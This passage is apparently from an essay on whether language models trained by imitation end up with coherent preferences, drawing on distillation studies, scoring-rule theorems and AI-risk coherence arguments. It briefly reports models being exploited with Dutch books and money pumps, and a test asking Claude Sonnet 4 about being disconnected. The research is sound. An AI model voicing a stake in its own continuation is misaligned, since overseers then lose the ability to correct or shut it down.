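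There is no cycle because nobody ranks the middle setting, B, last. The only possible ranking with A above B is therefore A, B, C. If A beats B, that ranking must have more than half of the probability, so A also beats C. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction.

The preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" form a cycle, and each can have a probability above one half only if the circular rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) together have more than half of the probability. Each circular ranking makes two of the three statements true, and each of the other three rankings makes only one true, so the three probabilities add up to one plus the share of the circular rankings. In Goldstein's table that share is 0.8. As with the three teachers, no single ranking can have more than half of the probability either. Voting theorists have calculated that the chance of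 a cycle is one in sixteen when the weights on the six rankings are drawn uniformly at random. Cycles become more common as options are added, but they never become certain.

Goldstein also claims too much in holding that a sampling model is open to a money pump as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings. If the rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, the model always prefers both A and B to C, so its answers cannot form a cycle when it is asked about each pair once. A trader could still ask about A and B repeatedly and charge for a swap each time the answer changed.

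Near-unanimity is thus enough to avoid the argument's conclusion, and some models may be close to it. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models with choice experiments designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations were in the chat versions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that next-word predictors must be intransitive, since base models are the purest next-word predictors. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies that no single ranking with independent noise could explain.

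### Each conversation as its own agent

Goldstein's examples put every question in a separate conversation. He concedes that nothing in principle prevents coherence if the model can see its earlier answers, and one might then say that each conversation has its own agent with its own coherent preferences. Whether a perfect imitator behaves this way depends on how its composite teacher produces transcripts.

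The three strict teachers rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In one kind of data, a teacher picked at random writes a whole transcript. In another, all three teachers vote on every answer, each with a weight of one third regardless of what the transcript already contains.

| Next answer | One teacher writes the whole transcript | Fresh vote on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| "A over B" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
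| "B over C", after that answer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "C over A", after both answers | 0 | 2/3 |
| All three in a row | 0 | 8/27 |

In the first column, each answer rules out a teacher until only the first teacher is left, and that teacher never picks C over A. In the second column, earlier answers give no information about the next one, and a greedy imitator completes the full preference cycle within a single conversation.

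Noise in the teachers' choices weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the teachers choose by the logistic formula with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the comparison of pooling methods, the imitator gives "C over A" a probability of 0.527 in a fresh conversation. After "A over B" and "B over C" from the same unknown teacher, the probability falls to 0.27, so a greedy imitator picks "A over C" and ends with a ranking. A sampling imitator still completes a cycle in 12.7% of conversations, the same rate as any one of these teachers. The rate rises to 25.2% when the three comparisons are made in separate conversations.

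Most books, letters and essays resemble the first column, because one person wrote each of them. A forum thread lies between the two columns. If a new strict teacher, again picked at random, may take over before each answer, the greedy imitator completes the cycle only when the chance of a takeover exceeds about 54%. An ensemble that averages several teachers' next-token probabilities with fixed weights resembles the second column, because the transcript never shifts the weights toward one teacher. The student can then be incoherent even within a conversation, unless the teachers themselves adapt to the transcript. Teachers that are language models may well do so, since they also condition on the earlier answers and tend to stay consistent with them.

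Goldstein's examples become coherent if the model uses one ranking or hypothesis throughout the conversation. Once the model has put A at 30%, only the first hypothesis remains, so it puts B at 40% and "A or B" at 70%. But if the casino asks about "A or B" first, the greedy model puts it at 30%, which eliminates the first hypothesis, and it then prices one of A and B at 10% and the other at 20%. Both conversations are coherent, but the price of the same bet depends on the order of the questions.

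A perfect imitator can be coherent within a context and incoherent across contexts. A trader can profit from this incoherence only if the model keeps its possessions after losing its memory of earlier trades. For example, an agent might have a permanent bank account but open a new conversation for each trade. Giving the agent a log of its past trades puts them all into one context, which helps prevent this exploitation if the imitator treats them as the work of one author.

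Goldstein likens such an agent to a resolute chooser, who sticks to an earlier choice even when they now prefer something else. Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a way out of money pumps. His objection does not apply to the first column of the table, where the imitator does not need to be resolute because its third answer follows the preferences of the only teacher who could have written the first two.

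### Separate and shared conversations in practice

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) cite Goldstein and compare the probabilities that models give in separate chats with those they give within one dialogue. They asked three models about related future events and looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one, ten tested whether an event was ever rated less likely than another event that implies it, and ten tested whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. With each question in a separate chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, it fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting common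 representation that would link one chat to another.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found the same pattern with share prices. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from them. When the model answered in separate sessions, a bettor could use its answers to guarantee a profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The guaranteed profit was almost 20 cents per dollar for the least coherent of the 15 models they tested. When they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the guaranteed profit shrank to about what rounding would produce.

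Their results also suggest that random sampling explains only part of the incoherence. Goldstein's Dutch book arises when a model spreads its probability over several answers and then picks one. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only modestly. Its answers were nearly fixed but inconsistent with one another, so it lacked the semantic coherence that Goldstein assumes. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less coherent.

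These experiments concern stated beliefs, and they used post-trained models, so they do not isolate the effect of imitation. Consistency within a dialogue also does not prove that the model has a settled opinion, because a model with its earlier numbers in context can work out which number should come next. Still, real models lose money in the way Goldstein describes, though not always for that reason. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers have exploited language models with both Dutch books and money pumps.

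### Coherent beliefs inside the model

A model may have coherent beliefs that its answers fail to express. Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can act only by setting the token probabilities. Friends outside see only incoherent bets, although the person is still as rational as before. Some researchers look for a model's beliefs in the token probabilities, for instance in how likely it is to say "yes" to a statement. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

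Goldstein has two replies. The first is that beliefs normally guide action together with desires. People do what they expect will get them what they want, but a language model produces an output because it is probable, and desire plays no part. The probabilities can't simply be reinterpreted as values, because when A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its value lies between their values. Goldstein grants that this reply is not decisive, since a network could in principle compute values in its inner layers and set its token probabilities to match. The second reply is that the outputs would be incoherent even then. But they would be incoherent only across contexts, which gives no reason to deny that a model has beliefs within one conversation.

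Goldstein has since become more open to the idea. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires. They describe an experiment by Shai and colleagues in which small models learned to predict sequences generated by a hidden process, and came to represent the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about that process. A whole-transcript imitator similarly needs a running estimate of which teacher is writing. Goldstein and Levinstein add that today's models update their beliefs during a conversation and lose the update afterwards, a loss they compare to ordinary human forgetting.

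### Probabilities that break semantic coherence

A model could also be coherent if the opening assumption were false. It might treat some questions as primary and make its other answers consistent with them. If it favoured A over B and B over C, it would then make A over C the more probable answer, even though its mixture of rankings favours C. Goldstein replies that such a model would predict text less accurately, so training should discourage it, but leaves the size of the trade-off for others to measure.

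In Goldstein's examples, the cycle disappears if the model lowers "C over A" from 0.6 to just under 0.5. This raises its loss on that question from 0.673 to 0.693, an increase of 0.02 nats. Repairing the Dutch book adds the same amount, because the model only has to move "A or B" from 0.6 on 30% and 0.4 on 70% to an almost even split. Removing the contradiction about whether A or B is true adds about 0.2 nats, because the model must lower "yes" from 0.8 to just under 0.5. So imitation does push against these repairs, as Goldstein expected, but in the two cases where the incoherence loses money, the push is slight enough that a small error in copying the teacher could cancel it.

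Alternatively, the model could become certain of one ranking. Goldstein thinks training prevents this, because text about preferences is as varied as text about anything else and because developers add penalties for extreme predictions. But when the teachers agree, cross-entropy rewards certainty, and a model that is certain of one ranking because it copies coherent teachers is coherent.

### The role-play view

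On one influential account, we should expect incoherence across conversations. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. The model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one character at the start.

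They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. The model has not chosen one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. The whole-transcript imitator works the same way, with teachers instead of objects.

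Shanahan and colleagues hold that a character can appear to have preferences but the simulator has none of its own. On this view, a preference cycle across three conversations is no more irrational than a disagreement among three characters in a novel. This answers the charge of irrationality, but if one account pays for all three characters' trades, its owner still loses money.

The role-play view is hard to test. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) point out that playing an agent looks much like being one, and that it is often unclear what versions of the view predict. Stable preferences across conversations might belong to the model, or to a character it plays every time. They also note that Shanahan later suggested that some dialogue agents may be best interpreted as having beliefs and intentions.

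In Anthropic's version, post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, which would bring a model closer to the near-unanimity that defeats Goldstein's argument. Suppose post-training raises the weight of the first of the three strict teachers to 90% and leaves the other two at 5% each. A greedy model would then follow the first teacher's ranking in every conversation, but a sampling model would still complete a cycle across three separate conversations about 9% of the time.

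## The case that imitation pushes toward coherence indirectly

Imitation could favour consistent preferences indirectly, even though cross-entropy has no term that rewards a consistent ranking. A perfect copy of a group with cyclic preferences would reproduce the cycles, but real models are imperfect copies with limited memory, and they learn from particular kinds of teacher. There are four possible ways this pressure could arise. Log loss penalises incoherent forecasts, storing contradictions takes up memory, pooling many teachers cancels their individual quirks, and the people who wrote the training text have had to keep their own preferences consistent.

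### Incoherent forecasts and log loss

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters always minimise their expected penalty by announcing the probabilities they believe. Log loss is proper, so the best imitator copies the teacher's 70–30 split between tea and coffee. Squared error, or the Brier score, is also proper. Absolute error is not, because someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6 but only 0.47 for announcing 0.65.

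De Finetti argued for coherent beliefs from squared error as well as from betting. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, both arguments lead to the same notion of coherence. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for a finite list of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, with the penalties added up over the events:

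- If a forecast violates the axioms of probability, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty however the events turn out.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every case.

Predd and colleagues illustrate this with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen without F. (E might be heavy rain and F any rain at all.) One forecaster gives E a probability of 0.6 and F 0.9. Another gives E 0.95 and F 0.55, which is incoherent because E cannot be more likely than F. The coherent forecast has the lower squared-error penalty in every case:

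| What happens | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| F only | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is represented as a point, with a 1 for every true event and a 0 for every false one. For "it rains" and "it stays dry", the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. A forecast of 0.51 for each lies just off that line. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both outcomes than the original forecast. The same argument works for other scoring rules with a different measure of distance, which for log loss is the KL divergence.

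Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes the theorem as covering strictly proper rules that are continuous and additive. Log loss meets these conditions, so the theorem applies to a language model that assigns probability 0.51 to "yes" for both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" If the answers in the training text always match the weather, the model's total loss on the two questions is 1.3867 nats whether or not it rains. Assigning 0.5 to each "yes" would reduce the loss to 1.3863 nats. The reduction is tiny because the original probabilities are only slightly incoherent. If the model had assigned 0.7 to each "yes", switching to 0.5 would reduce its loss by 0.17 nats.

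So there is some pressure toward coherent beliefs, but it comes from the facts. Training adjusts each answer separately toward the frequency of "yes" in the text, and the two answers become coherent because the frequencies of rain and dry weather add up to one. The theorem also doesn't imply that every coherent forecast is better than every incoherent one. For example, a model that puts 0.99 on rain and 0.01 on dry weather is coherent, but its total loss on the two answers is 9.2 on a dry day.

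A language model forecasts text, though, which limits what the theorem can show about its preferences. The three strict teachers rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. For the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", their answers are the points (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The exact copy's forecast of 2/3 for each statement is the average of these points, so it is a coherent forecast of what a teacher will write. By the second half of the theorem, no rival forecast can beat it in every case, even though the preferences the copy expresses form a cycle.

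The theorem does count against exaggerated cycles. Any strict ranking makes one or two of the three statements true. If a student puts 0.9 on each statement, its total loss over the three questions is 2.51 when two are true and 4.71 when one is. If it puts 2/3 on each, the losses are 1.91 and 2.60. The weaker cycle therefore has a lower loss for any mix of authors with strict rankings, as long as the same mix answers all three questions. The pressure stops once a mix of coherent authors could have produced the cycle.

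### The cost of storing contradictions

A set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. A student that stored a separate preference for each pair would need 124,750 numbers, but a student with a utility function needs only 500. Storing an arbitrary set of choices takes 124,750 bits, while storing a strict ranking takes about 3,800. A student without the capacity to store every choice might therefore learn the ranking first.

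Suppose that, for most pairs of the 500 outcomes, a composite teacher chooses the one that is higher in a single ranking nine times in ten, but for 1% of the pairs, about 1,250, it chooses the lower one nine times in ten. Nearly all of these exceptions create cycles.

| What the student stores | Loss per question |
|---|---|
| Nothing (50–50 on every pair) | 0.693 |
| The ranking | 0.342 |
| The ranking and all the exceptions | 0.325 |

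The ranking alone gives the student 95% of the possible improvement. It also helps on nearly every question, so its combined effect on the gradient is large. Even a student with enough capacity to learn everything would probably learn the ranking early. At that stage the student is more coherent than its teacher, which would suggest that imitation pushes toward coherence.

With more capacity and data, the exceptions become worth storing. Specifying one pair out of 124,750 takes about 17 bits, and storing an exception saves the student about 2.4 bits each time that question comes up, so the savings make up for the 17 bits after about seven appearances. The student then acquires the teacher's cycles one by one, starting with the most common questions. On this account, the effect should fade as models grow, so small students should be more coherent than large ones trained on the same composite.

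A more basic difficulty is that compression favours short descriptions, and some cycles can be described very briefly. For example, 500 teachers might rank 500 outcomes in the same circular order, each starting at a different point. If one outcome comes k places before another on the circle, the composite prefers it with probability (500 − k)/500. A student can match these probabilities exactly by storing each outcome's place on the circle, which takes 500 numbers and gives a loss of about 0.50 per question. If it stores 500 utilities instead, the best it can do is score every outcome equally, for a loss of 0.693. A student with room for only 500 numbers therefore does better by learning the cycle.

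*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes a related experiment with mathematics. Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 5,000 problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with an error. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all came from a single false rule. If training favours whatever compresses well, models should prefer correct solutions to random errors, but not to errors that follow a consistent false rule.

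Krestnikov measured the probability each model gave the correct answer as a share of the total it gave that answer and every error the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training set would score 50%. Against random errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. Against the consistent false rule, no model showed a preference for the truth, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. These scores were closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

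This pattern fits the compression explanation, but two direct tests of the mechanism did not support it. In the first, Krestnikov raised the number of false rules from one to ten, which should have made the errors harder to compress. The correct share instead fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the second, a single false rule required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, and the correct shares at 86 million parameters were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. There was no sign that longer rules fared worse. Krestnikov concludes that compression still motivates the work but has not been measured as the mechanism.

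The results for small models weren't clearer, either. When the errors in the training data were random, the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned the correct answer a probability of only 18.6%, partly because it spread probability over answers that never occurred in training. In a further experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 5 points above the 50% mark, but it fell to 7 points below when the models could learn which wrong answer the training set would use for each problem.

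This result is about sums and equations, so it applies to preferences only by analogy. A person's random inconsistencies resemble the random errors, and a second group of authors with its own firm ranking resembles the consistent false rule. If the analogy holds, training should filter out some of the random inconsistencies but none of the disagreement between firm rankings, which produces the cycle among the three strict teachers.

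### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, AI risk researcher Richard Ngo proposes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which they take to explain the intuitions they keep.

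Ngo summarises the idea as "grokking values". Grokking is a sudden improvement in how well a neural network handles new cases, long after its training loss has levelled off. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions that generalise. Ngo suggests that the same bias could merge an AI's separate values into a single broader one. An agent with conflicting values has no settled way to choose between them, and the broader value would give it a way to choose.

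The opposing tendency, which Ngo calls conservatism, is to keep the values one already has. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because neural networks have more capacity and data than brains and so less need to simplify. People readily systematize their moral views but rarely their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. For example, a system that wanted resources in general could end up wanting money if it trains only in settings where money is the only resource.

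Ngo mostly has in mind AIs that learn values from reward, and the idea applies differently to an imitator. Ngo distinguishes systematizing values, which trades simplicity against keeping one's existing values, from systematizing beliefs, which trades simplicity against fitting the data. A base model's representation of what the writers of its training text prefer is a belief about those writers. If the writers disagree, a theory that gives them all one utility function is simple but fits the text poorly, so training penalizes it. Training instead favors a simple theory of each kind of writer, plus a way to tell from the text which kind is writing.

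After imitation training, a developer can optimize a model's answers for joint consistency. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability, with the model predicting each answer given the earlier ones. The paper proves that searching for the most coherent set is equivalent to favouring answers with a short description, where the model's own probabilities determine the length. Its algorithm picks one question at a time and resamples the answer with the current answers to all the other questions in the prompt.

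The algorithm removes the cycle in one step when applied to an exact copy of the three strict teachers. It starts with "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", and redraws the third answer. If the copy treats the other two answers as one author's, it chooses "A over C", as it would in a single conversation. Further redraws don't change this ranking. If the algorithm had started with a different question, it would have settled on another teacher's ranking. So a pretrained model can contain the information needed for consistent answers, but making its answers consistent takes a second optimization, with an objective that compares answers to different questions.

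### Averaging over many teachers

Averaging across teachers can cancel out their individual careless choices. Suppose 25 teachers agree on underlying scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, but each teacher's log-odds on each pair also include an independent quirk, normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single teacher's preferences then form a cycle about 16% of the time. If a developer averages the 25 teachers' log-odds, the chance of a cycle falls to about one in 26,000.

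Something similar happens when a student learns from a small number of sampled answers. Suppose a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.6 each. A student that memorised the majority of nine answers per pair would get each pair wrong 27% of the time, and would end up with a cycle 20% of the time even though its teacher has a ranking. A student that learns from the teacher's full probabilities avoids this sampling noise. Fang and colleagues cite work by Menon and others, who argue that distillation helps partly because probabilities are steadier targets than single labels.

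But averaging removes only what the teachers do not share. If 300 teachers hold the three circular rankings, 100 each, their average has the same cycle as the average of three teachers, with each preference in it at 2/3. Adding more teachers in the same proportions makes the cycle more certain. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained improved on their teachers because different players blunder in different positions. Writers can want different things without any of them making a mistake, and those differences need not cancel.

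In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. The variance between groups was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts. The bias, meaning the error that remains in the average answer, did not change. Averaging would likewise not remove a preference cycle that comes from the mix of teachers.

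Averaging also helps little when a student samples its answers, unless someone lowers the sampling temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did with their chess models.

### Authors under pressure to be consistent

People lose money and arguments when their preferences conflict. A shopkeeper goes out of business if he keeps trading his way back to the same goods at a loss, and readers write in when a columnist contradicts last week's column. Much of what people publish has been corrected in this way. A model trained to imitate it will pick up the more coherent preferences that result, without making the mistakes itself.

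This is probably the simplest way for a base model to acquire consistent preferences. But as with the trading agents, the pressure comes from outside the imitation objective, here from the market or the readers.

A further problem is that correcting each author does not correct the group. Suppose every author starts with the same cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A, and repairs it by reversing one of the three choices. Those who reverse the last choice get the ranking A, B, C. Those who reverse the first get B, C, A, and those who reverse the second get C, A, B. If the three repairs are equally common, the authors now have the same rankings as the three strict teachers. A student that copies them across separate conversations still has the original cycle, but it makes each choice in the cycle with probability 2/3 instead of 1.

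People are also under more pressure to be consistent in some areas than in others. Nobody exploits a diner for money because he prefers soup to salad, salad to bread and bread to soup on different evenings. If this account is right, models trained to imitate people should be more consistent about prices and public morals than about food.

A small survey reported by Hägele and colleagues suggests that even capable people and organisations do not look very consistent from outside. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and large institutions do many more things than worms,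 so observers have more chances to notice a conflict. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most capable human authors are the most coherent.

### How closely students copy their teachers

Except for inheritance from human authors, these arguments depend on the student departing from its teacher in a helpful direction. Research on distillation shows that departures are common. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with its teacher. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

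A small student given enough examples agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement on new images when the teacher was an ensemble of five networks. The students often disagreed with their teachers on the training images too.

Agreement was low even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so lack of capacity was not the main cause. In one such case, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student's parameters part of the way from random values to the teacher's. Starting a quarter of the way was not enough, but starting three-eighths of the way raised agreement to nearly 100%. The optimizer could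 not find a perfect copy from a random start, even though one existed.

They also found that students matched larger ensembles more closely, in tests with up to 12 members. They suggest that adding members smooths out the probabilities of unlikely answers, which makes the target easier to fit. Pooling more members into a composite teacher may remove more quirks, but the student will then more accurately copy any cycles that remain.

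Stanton and colleagues' copying errors on film reviews can be roughly compared with the error needed to make a student coherent, since their student had only two answers to choose from, positive and negative. The average divergence from teacher to student was 0.124 nats with one teacher, 0.064 with three and 0.052 with five. The best Bradley–Terry student of the three strict teachers, which has no cycle, is 0.057 nats per question worse than an exact copy. Errors of the size they measured are therefore large enough to remove the cycle completely, but also to strengthen it, because an error of 0.057 nats in the other direction would raise the probability of each preference in the cycle from 2/3 to 0.81.

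Random errors in imitation do not favour coherence. Suppose a teacher is indifferent among A, B and C, and the student makes a small independent error on each pair. The student's most probable choices are then like three coin flips, so its preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though the teacher's are perfectly coherent. Errors push the student toward coherence only if they have some structure, such as a tendency to fit one score per option.

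Later work confirms that copying is imperfect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100%, although students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. For language models, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses, because next-token agreement is only a local test. According to this paper, distillation adds systematic distortions of its own, regardless of the teacher's quality.

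Some of these changes do not show up in ordinary test scores. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that compressing a model can alter its social biases while its measured performance looks fine. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report what a student has lost, rather than take a retained score as proof of success. Consistency of preferences could also change unnoticed. One could test whether it rises or falls by building a composite teacher with a known preference cycle, training students of several sizes on it, and comparing the strength of each student's cycle with the teacher's.

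### Imitating an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues came close to this design, with a coherent teacher in place of a divided one. The teacher was a simple program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. At each step the program moves a fixed distance downhill. This is about as coherent as a teacher can be, since every step serves one goal.

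They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the digits, using ordinary cross-entropy. For the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps on its own, with each predicted step setting its position for the next.

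They split the final error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the models' average end point lies from the true lowest point, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster. Larger models followed the teacher's path for longer, and their remaining error was mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

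This experiment is good evidence that pure imitation can transmit a goal. It also fits the idea that a student learns the simple overall pattern before the details. But the teacher's preferences had no cycles, so the experiment cannot show whether a student would learn acyclic preferences from a teacher whose preferences were cyclic.

Hägele and colleagues' main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It rose with model size in the synthetic experiment, but this does not by itself show that larger imitators have less coherent preferences, because a model's errors can be consistent even when its preferences are not. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C. A student who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has cyclic preferences but an error-incoherence of zero, because the student's choices never vary. A student who follows the correct ranking but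 slips at random on 5% of choices has an error-incoherence of 0.95, because nearly all of the squared error is variance.

The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", which drew complaints. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with almost no error could still score as highly incoherent, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the small models in the synthetic experiment missed the target because they were unable to reach it, so the result is little evidence about models that pursue the wrong goal. One of the paper's contributors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The senior author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised that the paper's accompanying blog post was rushed and said the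 revision makes clear that the measure is variance's share of the error, but still rejected the LessWrong post's reading of the paper.

The same caution applies to the paper's results on commercial models. Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Its relation to model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. These models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results do not isolate the effect of imitation.

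One example does involve something like a preference. Hägele and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected many times, and the model switched between the options on almost every sample. They chose the example because its variance was among the highest in the set. An agent indifferent between the two options would behave the same way, and so would a perfect imitator of writers who are evenly split.

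## What coherence theorems imply about trained systems

Some AI safety researchers expect capable AI systems to end up with consistent preferences however developers train them. They reason that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it wants, and that a capable agent would not tolerate the waste. If they are right, it hardly matters that cross-entropy has no term for consistency. They often cite coherence theorems, and much of the dispute is about what those theorems prove.

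### Waste without a trader

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens its argument with a money pump, but a later example works without a trader. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 for hygiene training that saves an expected 100. If he buys the transplant and skips the training, the opposite choice would have saved an expected 99 more lives and left him with $990,000 more.

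More generally, either Robert's choices fit a single price per life, whether or not he has one in mind, or he could save more people by spending the same money differently. For example, he might accept all options that save a life for under $500,000 and refuse those that cost more per life. The fit is only approximate when an option costs more than the remaining budget.

The same reasoning applies to agents who want several things. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends up with five apples and an orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, the second only if it is worth at most two, and the third only if it is worth at most three. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated because making no trades would have left her with three more apples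 and the same number of oranges.

A similar argument for the independence axiom uses a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss. Before the toss, someone with both preferences would pay a penny to switch from the smaller prize to the larger one. If they won the toss, they would pay another penny to switch back.

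Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that does not visibly waste what it wants will look to us roughly as if it had probabilities and a utility function. He concedes in footnotes that none of his demonstrations is a proof, and that they assume the agent wants more of whatever it is losing.

For an imitator, the scarce resource is capacity, and more capacity allows a lower loss. If training could lower the total loss by moving capacity from legal contracts to recipes, the student is not yet the best of its size. So the argument implies that the best student is consistent in how it trades errors on one kind of text against errors on another, but it implies nothing about the student's choices among A, B and C. An exact copy of the three strict teachers has the lowest possible loss and still chooses in a cycle. Likewise, a student that predicts people's answers to the two Allais questions well will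 favour the certain million and the 45% chance, because most people do.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action a after every history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise.

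If a utility function gives 1 for each action a policy takes and 0 for any other, that policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. A robot that only twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A" both maximize utility in this sense. Neither seems to want anything, and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean. So we can't conclude that a system pursues goals just because it is intelligent or maximizes some utility function. Shah accepts that people may still choose to build goal-directed systems, but the theorems don't imply that they will.

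A language model's prompt is part of its history, so Shah's construction can turn any apparent preference cycle into consistent preferences over histories. The utility function assigns 1 to answering "A" after "A or B?", "B" after "B or C?" and "C" after "C or A?". By this standard every language model is coherent, even one that outputs only commas. These answers form a cycle only if we assume that A is the same outcome whether the alternative is B or C. That assumption is natural for sums of money or employment contracts, and the calculations about the three teachers relied on it, but it does not come from the theorems.

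### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an agent can be incoherent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace imagines a software assistant that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week for a more restricted membership than the original $5 one.

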